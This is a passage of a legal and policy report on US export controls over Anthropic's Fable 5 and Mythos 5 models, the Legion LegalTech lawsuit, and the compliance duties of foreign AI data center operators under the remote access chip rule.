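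Lutnick cited two powers. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, provides for interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. The statute mentions informing a person of a license requirement as one way to impose such a control, which supports the government's position. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power.

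But the section covers technologies that the government has already identified as emerging or foundational, and identifying them requires an interagency process and public notice. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether the department had followed that process for Anthropic's models. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said in July that the "is-informed" letter had not needed an interagency review, according to S&P Global. That may be right for such letters in general, but it does not explain how the models met section 4817's requirements.

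The other power was § 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a license for specific exports of any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. It does not require the government to identify an emerging technology first. But it concerns only the military intelligence of a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the letter covered every foreign person.

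Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about military intelligence, but calls a worldwide license requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) contrasts the requirement with earlier letters, which typically restricted semiconductor exports to specific parties in China.

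The government's best answer is that anyone can open an account from anywhere. A Chinese intelligence officer could sign up through a company in Canada, so blocking only users in the listed countries would achieve little. This is a fair description of online services, but the same reasoning would let BIS use § 744.22 against any customer anywhere, for almost any product that is easy to pass on, so the country list would no longer limit anything.

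The department could also have tried to use 4E091, which stayed in the regulations until November. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this unlikely because BIS had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS had only stopped enforcing it. Even if BIS had resumed enforcing the rule, 4E091 would have covered only the weights, which Anthropic's customers never receive.

### Whether a model is "technology"

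Under the EAR, "technology" means, roughly, information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. A blueprint for a missile engine is one example.

The weights of a general-purpose model are information, but it is hard to say what they are necessary for. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter does not name any item that Fable or Mythos is needed to develop, produce or use. The definition of technology includes the word "models", but has done so since at least 1996 and was not written with AI in mind.

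In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS classified model weights as technology by placing them under 4E091, where the E stands for technology. Most commentators accept that weights at least plausibly fit that category. The June letter went further by naming the "Claude Mythos 5 Model" and "Claude Fable 5 Model" as the controlled items, without distinguishing the weights from the running service. Mayer Brown says the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology.

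### Whether answering a prompt is a release

Even if the models are technology, Anthropic needs a license only if it exports them. The letter relied on two kinds of export: sending or taking the model out of the United States, and a deemed export, which requires a *release* of technology or source code to a foreign person.

When a customer in Toronto asks Fable a question, a server sends back the model's answer, and the customer never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS has long treated this kind of remote software use as a service outside the EAR. It also explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release either. Harvard Law Review therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an ordinary exchange with Fable as a release. The House's vote for the Remote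 Access Security Act also suggests that BIS lacks power over remote use, since it would not need the bill otherwise.

The letter had a much better basis in some situations than in others:

| What happens | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic copies Fable's weights to a data center in Ireland. | Yes, if weights are controlled software or technology. |
| A Canadian researcher in San Francisco works directly with the weights. | Probably a deemed export. |
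| An Indian engineer in Texas asks Fable to check some code. | Doubtful, because the engineer receives only an answer. |
| A customer in Toronto does the same. | Doubtful, for the same reason. |
| Fable's answer contains technical details needed to build a controlled weapon. | The answer itself might be one. |

The government's strongest case thus concerns Anthropic's own foreign staff, which is awkward. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) observes that a control on the weights could keep out some of the researchers who were needed to fix the jailbreak.

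It is debatable whether showing model weights to foreign staff in the United States is a deemed export. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code (compiled software), and weights resemble object code because a machine runs them and a person who opens the file sees only billions of numbers. If a court classed weights as object code, Anthropic could show them to a Canadian researcher in San Francisco without making a deemed export, but it would still need to comply with any license requirement for sending them to Canada.

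### The argument from distillation

The government could argue that giving someone remote access to Fable amounts to slowly handing over the model, because the user could copy its capabilities through *distillation*. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model huge numbers of questions and uses the replies to train its own model. Anthropic itself has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted capabilities from its models in this way.

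Harvard Law Review responds by pointing to the object code rule. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the original source code from object code, but it takes a lot of effort and the results are imperfect. BIS does not treat releasing object code as releasing source code merely because this is possible. By the same reasoning, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every answer a release of the model.

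The comparison with reverse engineering is imperfect, because distillation may be cheaper and more useful. But distillation takes a very large number of requests, far more than one person would make when asking for help with a spreadsheet. A control aimed at distillation would limit how many answers a customer can collect or what it can do with them. A ban based on nationality blocks that person, but a laboratory could still collect answers through an American front company.

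### Outputs as the controlled item

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things the government might want to control: the weights, the model's outputs, and access to the running model. He suggests that some outputs could count as technology. If Fable gives a user information necessary to develop controlled equipment or software for cyberattacks, that information may be subject to the EAR, just as a manual containing it would be.

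This theory avoids the argument about release, because the user plainly receives the answer. It also fits the government's worry better than a theory based on the weights. But it supports a much smaller control than the one Lutnick imposed, because most of what Fable writes has nothing to do with controlled items. His letter also did not mention individual outputs or name the items they might help someone develop. Harvard Law Review adds that answers the model has not yet given provide only potential access, which BIS does not count as a release.

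Rozenshtein accepts that the theory could justify a total ban only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, so the legal question depends on the disputed jailbreak. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak exposed only minor flaws that other models could find, this justification largely fails.

Free speech is another possible obstacle. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Fortune that courts have treated published computer code as protected speech, and that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Harvard Law Review says Anthropic might also rely on the EAR's exclusion for published software. That argument seems less promising for the models themselves, since Anthropic sold access to Fable but never published it.

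Rozenshtein finds the legal framework for the order "facially plausible", but his analysis came out before the letter's text was public. Based on the reported text, the government would have a reasonable case for covering copies of the weights but a weak one for covering ordinary customers, whom the letter affected most.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. Its developers include Canadians working in Canada, who could no longer use Fable 5. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* that Legion sued on June 23 in the federal court in Washington, DC, asking a judge to cancel the directive. The case number is 1:26-cv-02225.

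Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It argues that the directive exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The emergency powers act, the legal basis for most US sanctions, does not let the president restrict "informational materials", and Legion says this category includes Fable and its answers.

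The department lifted the restrictions a week after Legion sued. No ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026, and the government can argue that there is nothing left for a court to cancel. Legion could reply that the department may do the same thing again without warning, and Lutnick's and Kessler's statements support that argument. Legion would also have to overcome the Export Control Reform Act's exemption from the usual form of court review. The courts may therefore not decide whether access to a model is an export until the government sends another such letter.

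### Why published weights escape

Published weights are outside the EAR, and the AI Diffusion Rule did not change this. As Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains, 4E091 left out models whose weights are freely available to the public.

The exclusion has a practical reason as well as a legal one. People around the world can copy a file within hours of its release, and nobody can recall the copies. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, makes the same point about containing global distribution. A closed model is easier to control because the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did within five hours.

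The government therefore has the most power over the models whose developers already supervise their users. Anthropic could filter requests to Fable, close accounts and keep records for 30 days to investigate misuse. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and run it in private. According to Anthropic, Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws that Fable found in Amazon's test. Lutnick could not make its Chinese developer withdraw it by sending a letter.

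Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right "chokepoints". The law offers four main places to apply them:

| Point of control | What the government can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | Tell a developer that it needs a license to release the weights. | It would not reach most foreign developers, and could violate free speech rights. |
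| Training | Restrict the chips, or attach conditions to their licenses. | Developers can use chips they already have or train smaller models. |
| Running the model | Restrict chips for data centers that serve restricted companies. | A modest number of chips can serve many users. |
| Expert help | Require US persons to get a license before assisting certain projects. | The rule covers only WMD and military intelligence. |

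Conditions on chips can even restrict publication, as the January 2026 terms for H200s seem to do for Chinese cloud companies.

Controls on running a model matter more as models grow. A company in Shenzhen can download a trillion-weight model for free, but at 16 bits per weight it needs about 2,000 gigabytes of fast memory to hold the model. That takes 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, plus more memory to handle users' requests. US law covers the chips but not the model. However, 25 is far below the 758 H100s at which the remote access rule begins to apply, and compressing the weights to 4 bits would cut the number to about seven. Chip controls can limit how widely a company offers a published model more easily than they can stop the company from using one.

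### Review before release

Since the controls on Anthropic ended, the main federal process for deciding who gets a new model first has been voluntary. President Trump created it with Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, ten days before the Anthropic letter. Developers can give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, so officials can test them for dangerous cyber capabilities. Developers can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

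On June 26, the day Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for American institutions, OpenAI similarly limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request and described the limit as a short-term step.

On June 30, Anthropic also promised to give designated agencies early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said it would assign technical staff to help test them, tell the government about serious jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government research.

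Foreign customers have little say in this process. When BIS plans to deny an export license, it tells the applicant why and lets the applicant respond. According to published accounts, the executive order gives no comparable rights to, for example, a German hospital that is not on a list of trusted partners, and the hospital may not know that such a list exists. When Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for American organizations, it was still negotiating with the government over access for its international partners, although the license requirement had ended.

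HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the process is when the government can impose export controls on a developer that does not cooperate. Kessler came close to confirming this in July. Asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department testing body, as the place where such evaluations happen.

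Kessler expected the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models. As of early December 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not appear to have published any. BIS describes the rule it announced in November as covering chips and servers, although the announcement's title refers to remote access to "American Super Intelligence Technology", which could suggest models. A company in Toronto can use Fable today without anyone needing a license.

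The rule could still affect model services indirectly. If a data center in Osaka used 1,000 H100s to run a chatbot for a Beijing company's customers, BIS might count those chips as computing power provided for that company. The operator's next shipment would then need a license, whichever model the chips ran.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could control models more transparently through ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for sensitive items that are not yet on the control list. BIS would publish the technical features that make a model a concern, and the same limits would apply to every American developer. Foreign customers could see in advance which models they might lose. BIS would first have to define a dangerous capability precisely enough for a regulation, and decide whether it is controlling a model's weights, its outputs or access to the service.

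## What companies outside the United States have to do

A foreign company's duties under US export law depend on whether it ships AI chips, houses them, rents them out, trains models on them or lends money against them. Many companies do more than one of these. Speedmatrix, for example, bought servers, installed them in other companies' buildings and rented them out, so it had the duties of both a buyer and a cloud operator.

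### Duties by role

| Role | What triggers a duty | What to check | Who applies for a license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip reseller | Selling or shipping the chips, even within one country | The buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent, and who uses the data center | The reseller, or the American exporter if the chips leave from the United States |
| Data center owner that only rents out space | Learning of a violation involving chips in its building | Who the tenant is and whether it has the licenses it needs | Usually the tenant |
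| Cloud operator | Receiving chips, serving restricted companies or changing how it uses the chips | Who owns its customers, what they run and how much computing power they get | The supplier for new chips, the operator for existing services and changes of use |
| Customer that trains models | Making statements about itself, or training for someone else | Whom the model is for and what it will do | Usually the supplier or operator; US persons on its staff may need their own license |
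| Host of another company's model | Running the model for a restricted company | Who owns the developer and who receives the service | Whoever supplies the chips or changes their use |
| Lender | Learning of a violation, or seizing chips | The borrower's licenses, their conditions and its customers | Whoever sells or moves the seized chips |

A reseller has to work out whether it needs a license before each sale. In Malaysia it nearly always does, unless the buyer has an American headquarters or parent. Under Part 748 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), only someone in the United States can apply to export goods from there, so a Malaysian buyer has to rely on its American supplier to apply. For a reexport or an in-country transfer, the foreign company can apply itself or appoint an American agent.

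A landlord's obligations are less clear. After a change of use, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects an application from the "owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". The phrase "making the transfer" suggests that a landlord supplying only space, power and cooling does not need to apply, because it does not decide who uses the chips. It could still violate General Prohibition Ten by continuing to store chips that it knows are involved in a violation. A landlord therefore has good reason to ask about its tenant's customers and to reserve the right to end the lease.

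Cloud operators have the most to do. Under the remote access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centers to check their customers thoroughly and find out whether a person or company in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls any of those customers, even through intermediaries. Operators also have to give their suppliers accurate information, because suppliers cannot otherwise tell whether a shipment needs a license.

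A customer that trains models rarely applies for a license, but the operator's compliance depends on what the customer tells it. If a Singapore contractor rents 800 H100s to train a model for a Beijing company, the operator may exceed the threshold without knowing it. The contractor should tell the operator who its client is before the work starts. The finished model is usually easier to deal with because BIS deleted the control list entry for model weights. A model that a Malaysian company trains in Malaysia is probably outside the EAR, though a license condition on the chips could still limit what the company does with the model.

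For a company that hosts someone else's model, the developer's nationality matters less than who the computing power is for. If a Thai company downloads an open-weight Chinese model and runs it for Thai banks, the Chinese developer gets no computing power, so those chips should not count toward the threshold. If the developer instead pays the Thai company to run the model for the developer's own customers, the chips probably count, because the Thai company is providing computing power for a restricted company.

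A lender does not need a license just to make a loan, but it could breach General Prohibition Ten if it keeps financing chips that it knows are involved in a violation. BIS advised banks in October 2024 to watch for this risk. The lender may also find it hard to sell its collateral. If a borrower in Johor defaults and the lender seizes 1,000 H100s, selling them to another Malaysian company requires a US license. Taking over the borrower's shares instead may avoid the need for a license, because the same legal entity keeps the chips. This does not work if the new owner is a restricted company that wants to buy more chips.

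On November 13, banking executives said that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). BIS announced the rule three days later, so the executives were reacting to the smuggling investigations and the prospect of new controls.

### Classify the chips and trace their history

An operator should start with an inventory of its AI chips that lists each model's name, quantity, location and ECCN. The manufacturer can usually supply the ECCN. The operator needs it for the complete server as well as the chip, because the two can have different ECCNs.

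The operator then needs to find out who sold it each batch of chips, where the batch shipped from, and whether the seller used a license, used an exception or needed neither. Controlled goods leaving the United States usually come with an invoice stating that the US government has authorized them only for the named country and user. Chips shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan may lack this statement even though they are subject to the same law.

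If there was a license, the operator should ask the supplier for a written list of the conditions that apply to it. If the supplier needed a license and did not have one, the operator should get legal advice before it sells or moves the chips. BIS's May 2026 reprieve may let the operator keep using them in the meantime.

### Find out who the customers are and what they run

For each customer, an operator needs to know:

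- its legal name, its headquarters and every company above it up to the ultimate parent
- any owners or controlling persons in a D:5 country or Macau
- whether it uses the computing power itself or resells it
- whether it is training or running models for someone else
- what kind of system it runs, and whether that could have a military-intelligence or WMD purpose
- how many chips it can use at once, of which model and at which sites

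Company registers show who holds the shares, but the holder may be another company in a country whose register isn't public. Audited accounts are often more helpful, because international accounting standards require a company to name its parent and the party that ultimately controls it. Malaysia and Singapore use versions of these standards. A customer that has no accounts yet can provide a signed ownership chart, which the operator should compare with what it already knows, such as who pays the bills and where users log in from.

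Recording ownership percentages also makes sense. The Affiliates Rule would give companies an "affirmative responsibility" to determine who owns the foreign parties they deal with, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists*. An operator that collects the percentages now will not have to go back to every customer if the rule's suspension ends in January.

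Verifying what a customer runs is harder, because an operator that inspected its customers' code or data could breach its own confidentiality promises. The operator can still see how many chips a job uses, how long the job runs and how much data moves between servers. Training a large model tends to keep many chips busy for weeks, while the load from serving users often rises and falls with the time of day. An operator can use these patterns to identify an implausible description from a customer, but not to confirm a plausible one, since recommender systems also need training.

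### Add up the computing power

The operator then adds up the TPP (the EAR's measure of chip performance) that restricted companies can use, leaving out commercial recommender systems. If it runs several sites as one system, it has to combine their totals.

An operator should count the most chips a customer can use at once, not the customer's average use. Cloud customers can often request more chips automatically, so a Chinese developer that normally uses 600 H100s might take 800 for one night. That would put the data center over the threshold of 12 million TPP before anyone in sales or legal noticed. A fixed limit in the software that assigns the chips is much safer than one that exists only in the contract.

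### A Malaysian operator with 4,000 H100s

Suppose a Malaysian-owned operator has 4,000 H100s at one site in Johor. At 15,832 TPP each, they total about 63.3 million TPP. The threshold applies to how much of that capacity restricted companies can use, not to the site's total.

The operator has checked the tenants using 2,600 of its chips and found that none is a restricted company or works for one. It has three other tenants:

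| Tenant | H100s | TPP | What the operator knows | What it must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI developer | 600 | 9,499,200 | It is a restricted company, so all its chips count. | What is the model for? Does the developer also rent chips here through anyone else? |
| Singapore reseller | 300 | 4,749,600 | The reseller has no Chinese parent, but will not name its clients. | Where do the clients and their parents have their headquarters? How many chips can each use? |
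| Chinese retailer | 500 | 7,916,000 | It is a restricted company that says it runs only a recommender system. | Does anything else run on these chips? Could the retailer change that without telling the operator? |

The operator should also check all three tenants against the Entity List, whatever the total.

Up to 757 H100s fit under the threshold. The developer uses 600, which leaves 157 for all other restricted use. The answers from the reseller and the retailer therefore decide the result:

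| Reseller's chips used by restricted companies | Retailer's chips used for other work | Chips that count | TPP | Over 12 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 600 | 9,499,200 | No |
| 157 | 0 | 757 | 11,984,824 | No |
| 158 | 0 | 758 | 12,000,656 | Yes |
| 300 | 0 | 900 | 14,248,800 | Yes |
| 100 | 100 | 800 | 12,665,600 | Yes |
| 0 | 500 | 1,100 | 17,415,200 | Yes |
| 300 | 500 | 1,400 | 22,164,800 | Yes |

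In the fifth row, neither the reseller's 100 chips nor the retailer's 100 would put the operator over the threshold alone. Each company might believe its own chips were harmless, and only the operator can see the total.

These figures count all restricted companies together, which is the safer reading of the rule. If BIS applied the threshold to each customer separately, none of the three tenants would exceed it. But the developer might also be one of the reseller's unnamed clients. If it used 158 of the reseller's chips in addition to its own 600, the operator would exceed the threshold under either reading.

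The operator may not need the names of the reseller's clients if the reseller certifies where each client and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and agrees to a software limit of 150 chips for restricted companies. Apart from the recommender system, restricted companies could then use at most 750 H100s, or 11,874,000 TPP. Without such an agreement, the operator should treat all 300 chips as restricted and either apply for a license or remove at least 143 chips from restricted use. Assuming that the clients are all unrestricted would be unwise, because BIS could treat that as willful avoidance of the facts.

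BIS excludes the retailer's recommender systems, not the retailer itself. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes the exclusion more broadly, as an exemption for online retailers and social media companies. If the retailer uses 158 of its H100s for a customer service chatbot, the operator crosses the threshold even if the reseller has no restricted clients.

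What the operator has to do next depends on when it crossed:

- If restricted companies were already using more than 12 million TPP before November 19, 2026, the operator needs a license by February 17, 2027 to continue. It could also reduce their use below the threshold by then.
- If the reseller's first Shenzhen client arrives in January 2027 and takes 200 chips, the operator is changing how it uses its chips. It needs a license before that service begins and has no 90-day grace period.
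- If the operator orders more chips, its supplier needs a license even if the total is below the threshold, because the operator is in Malaysia and has no American parent.

Garekar's article also says that the whole rule takes effect 90 days after publication. An operator that relied on this could break the law in the second and third cases, because the 90-day delay applies only to services that already existed.

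If the reseller replaced its H100s with B200s, restricted companies would exceed the threshold with 70 chips instead of 158. The operator should therefore set its limits in TPP and recalculate them whenever it installs a new chip model.

If the operator comments on BIS's counting method, it can mark commercial details as confidential, but it must then also provide a version for the public file. It can request an advisory opinion on a question about its own business.

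### Put the limits into contracts

The operator depends on facts that its tenants control, so its contracts need to require them to provide those facts and keep them up to date. Morrison Foerster advise data center operators and cloud companies to review their contracts as well as their customer checks. In the Johor example, the main terms might be:

| Term | How it would work in the example |
|---|---|
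| Ownership | Every tenant names its ultimate parent and gives notice before its ownership changes. |
| Capacity | Restricted companies cannot use more than a set amount of TPP, including through resellers. |
| Resale | The reseller checks its clients, gives the operator the results and puts the same terms in its own contracts. |
| Purpose | The retailer runs only its recommender system and asks before it runs anything else. |
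| License conditions | Each tenant agrees in writing to the conditions that affect it. |
| Records | Tenants keep evidence of who used the chips and provide it on request. |
| Suspension | The operator can stop the service if it lacks a necessary license, without paying damages. |

The resale term has to apply to every reseller in the chain. If the Singapore reseller's client can resell to a fourth company without checking that company, the operator's contract offers little protection.

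The suspension term also needs a clear trigger. A tenant might reject a clause that lets the operator cut off its service on suspicion alone. But if the operator can act only after BIS has found a violation, it may have to choose between breaking US law and breaking its contract. One compromise is to let the operator suspend access to the affected chips while it investigates a specific warning sign, and require it to restore access promptly if the tenant can explain it.

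The operator also has contracts with its lenders and any landlord. A loan agreement may require it to comply with export law and report violations, so a problem with 158 chips could put it in default on a loan for the whole site.

### Keep records and send reports

Part 762 of the EAR generally requires companies to keep export records for five years from the latest relevant event, such as the original export or a later reexport or transfer that the company knows of. The part applies to people and companies "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", so it is somewhat unclear how far it covers foreign operators. An operator that holds or wants a license should assume it is covered.

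The rule was not designed for continuous services. A rental might last four years after the chips arrive, and the records of its last month could matter most. The safest approach is to keep everything for five years after the rental ends, including:

- invoices, classifications, licenses and supplier notices
- ownership checks, with the date and the evidence behind each decision
- the number and model of chips that each tenant could use at any time
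- tenants' statements about their work and their own clients
- questions about warning signs and how the operator resolved them

The access records should be detailed enough to recalculate the restricted total for any past date. If BIS requests a record, the company must not destroy it without permission, even after the five-year retention period ends.

An operator may also have to send regular reports. For example, a license may require quarterly lists of tenants. An American-owned operator in Malaysia should expect to give site and ownership details to its supplier on time, because the supplier may need them for its own reports to BIS.

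### Act when the use or the owner changes

A check on a tenant at the start of a contract can soon be out of date, so an operator should repeat it when the tenant wants more chips, starts reselling, changes the kind of system it runs or gets a new owner.

Suppose the Johor operator has limited restricted companies to 750 H100s. A Shenzhen company then buys all the shares of a Malaysian tenant that uses another 50. Restricted companies can now use 800 chips, or 12,665,600 TPP, although the operator has not signed a new customer or moved a server. If the operator knows about the sale, it should reduce the tenant's access or get a license before the sale closes. The contract should therefore require tenants to give notice before their ownership changes.

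If a restricted company buys the operator, all the chips the operator uses itself might count toward the threshold, and its suppliers would face the headquarters test on every new order. The buyer's lawyers should examine both issues before the buyer signs, because a data center's value depends on whether its operator can keep buying chips.

The operator also needs a procedure for getting rid of old chips, since reselling even a nearly worthless H100 within Malaysia requires a license. Sending one to a recycler could also require a license if the recycler might resell it in working order.

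### Disclose violations

A company that discovers a possible violation should first stop the activity and preserve the records. For example, if the reseller's Shenzhen client had used 300 chips for two months without a license, the operator would cut off the client's access, save the logs and identify everyone involved.

The May 2026 guidance directs companies to § 764.5 of the EAR, which explains how to make a *voluntary self-disclosure* to BIS's Office of Export Enforcement. For a minor violation, the company can send a short account. For a more serious one, it sends an initial notice and generally has 180 days to submit a full account of what happened, why, and who was involved. A disclosure can reduce the penalty, but usually only if BIS receives it before the government learns of the violation from someone else.

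Disclosure does not lift General Prohibition Ten, so the company may still be unable to use, sell or service the chips. It can ask BIS for permission to do so under § 764.5. For an operator with hundreds of innocent tenants, this request may be more urgent than submitting the full account.

Foreign operators also face the risk that BIS will put them on the Entity List for conduct they disclosed themselves, and § 764.5 does not rule this out. Staying silent is risky too, because the supplier, a tenant or a bank may disclose the conduct first.

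### Rules in Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia's trade ministry introduced its export and transshipment permit for US AI chips on July 14, 2025 under the catch-all provision of the Strategic Trade Act, which requires at least 30 days' notice before a shipment. The permit covers less than the US rules in some ways and more in others:

| What the Malaysian operator does | US license? | Malaysian permit? |
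|---|---|---|
| Imports 100 H100s from Taiwan | Yes | No |
| Sells 100 used H100s to another Malaysian-owned company | Yes | No |
| Starts renting 1,000 H100s to a Beijing company for AI training | Yes | No |
| Sends 100 H100s to a Japanese company in Osaka with no restricted customers | Generally no | Yes |

Malaysian trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on November 18 that data center operators should comply with the US rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). But The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that he was also asking Washington to clarify its licensing requirements and how it would treat data center services for third parties.

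The Malaysian government planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once Washington had officially communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Operators should not wait for that notice, because the rule took effect when the US government published it in the Federal Register, its official journal, and the February deadline does not depend on any message to Malaysia. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls for more guidance and support for companies dealing with US licensing.

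On December 1, The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from other countries. This is nearly the reverse of the US position, since BIS exempts American companies from the new location-based license and requires one for most others. Anwar's statement does not change what a Malaysian-owned operator needs from BIS. A direct legal conflict would arise only if Malaysia prohibited its companies from complying with the US rule, which his statement alone does not do.

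Malaysia is also enforcing its own law. Its customs service and other agencies are helping to review AI chip shipments for illegal reexports (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). An operator should therefore keep its import papers and be able to show where each chip is now, even if it has no Chinese customers.

Singapore requires permits to export or transship items on its own list of strategic goods, and it prohibits unlicensed exports of any goods meant for weapons of mass destruction. Those rules alone do not require a data center to count the chips that Chinese customers rent. Garekar writes that all data centers in Singapore will need to audit who owns their clients, but that duty comes from the US rule.

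Companies can also break Singapore law by lying to get chips. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations in server purchases, including a case involving the American server maker Super Micro. In a joint statement, two ministries said they do not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, including export controls. The ministries are also discussing with US officials how Singapore companies could get "trusted access". Until the two governments reach an agreement, a Singapore-owned operator needs the same license as a Malaysian-owned one.

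### China's measures against foreign restrictions

A company that follows the US rule may face a legal claim in China. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). It already has several legal tools:

- The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organizations and individuals to carry out, or help carry out, a foreign country's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organizations. Those harmed can sue in a Chinese court.
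- Under the ministry's blocking rules of the same year, China can order people and companies not to comply with foreign laws that unjustifiably restrict Chinese trade with a third country.
- The ministry can put a foreign company on its Unreliable Entity List and restrict its trade or investment in China.

China's blocking rules closely fit the Johor example, because the US rule restricts business between a Chinese customer and a Malaysian operator. But an order under these rules mainly binds Chinese citizens and companies. The Malaysian operator would face more legal risk under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which does not have the same limit.

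China has threatened to use its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law over chips before. When BIS warned companies in May 2025 against using certain Huawei AI chips, the Commerce Ministry said that anyone who helped carry out the US measures might violate the law.

An operator with no assets, staff or investors in China may have little to fear from a Chinese judgment. The risk is much greater for one that buys its power equipment from China or belongs to a group with a factory in Shenzhen. Such an operator can lower the risk by asking every customer the same ownership questions, applying for a license before it refuses service, and ending only the part of a rental that exceeds the threshold. Even then, a Chinese court could still decide that the operator was carrying out a discriminatory measure.

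Chinese tenants may also have trouble answering the operator's questions. China's Data Security Law prohibits organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese tenant might refuse to provide user records if it knows the operator will send them to BIS. The operator could ask for less, such as the number of chips and the headquarters of each user, but it might have to turn the tenant away if it can't get even that.

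### Privacy and discrimination law

Most of the US rules do not require an operator to ask about customers' nationality. The headquarters test applies to companies, so a Malaysian-owned start-up does not become restricted by employing a Chinese citizen. An operator that blocks all users with Chinese passports would exclude people the rules allow and miss a company headquartered in Beijing whose account manager is Malaysian.

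Operators still need some information about individuals. BIS expects them to check for control by persons in D:5 countries, which may require an owner's name and place of residence. A license condition could also exclude people of particular nationalities. In these cases, the operator should collect only the information it needs, limit who can see it and tell people how it will use it.

European privacy law lets companies process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only one under EU or member state law. A German cloud company checking customers for US export purposes would therefore normally have to show a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the people concerned. It would need to examine separately whether it could send their details to BIS. Company names and chip counts raise fewer problems because they usually aren't personal data.

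Discrimination law varies by country. In Britain, the Equality Act treats nationality as part of race and applies to services for the public. A British provider that refused individual customers just because they were Chinese citizens could face a claim, and the US headquarters test would not be a good justification. Refusing a company because of where its parent is headquartered would be easier to defend. An operator that needs a nationality check to meet a license condition should ask BIS whether screening by employer or location would be enough.

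The European Union also has a law that forbids companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. It covers a list of US measures, mainly on Cuba and Iran, but not the AI chip rules.

### Contracts signed before the rule

Many operators agreed before November 2026 to supply Chinese customers. If one of them cannot get a license, it may have to reduce or end a service it has promised for several more years. Whether it owes damages depends mainly on the contract and its governing law.

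A good export control clause may let the operator suspend the service when it lacks a required license. Without one, the operator might rely on a *force majeure* clause, which excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent performance. Such clauses often mention government action, but it may be unclear whether this includes a foreign government's rules. The clauses also tend to require reasonable efforts to overcome the obstacle, so an operator that never applied for a license would have a weak case.

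The general law may not help the operator much either. Under Malaysia's Contracts Act, a contract becomes void if performance becomes impossible or unlawful. English law, which governs many international contracts, will generally not enforce an obligation that is illegal in the place of performance. But renting out chips in Johor remains legal under Malaysian law, so a tenant could argue that a US license requirement makes the service risky for the operator without making it unlawful in Malaysia.

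A tenant may also propose a different arrangement, such as moving the work to an affiliate in another country. In 2024 the UK Supreme Court decided a shipping dispute in which US sanctions threatened to delay payments in dollars, and the customer offered to pay in euros instead. The court held that the shipowner's duty to make reasonable efforts did not require it to accept something the contract had not provided for. By the same reasoning, an operator under an English-law contract could probably refuse an arrangement that the contract does not provide for, especially one meant to avoid the threshold.

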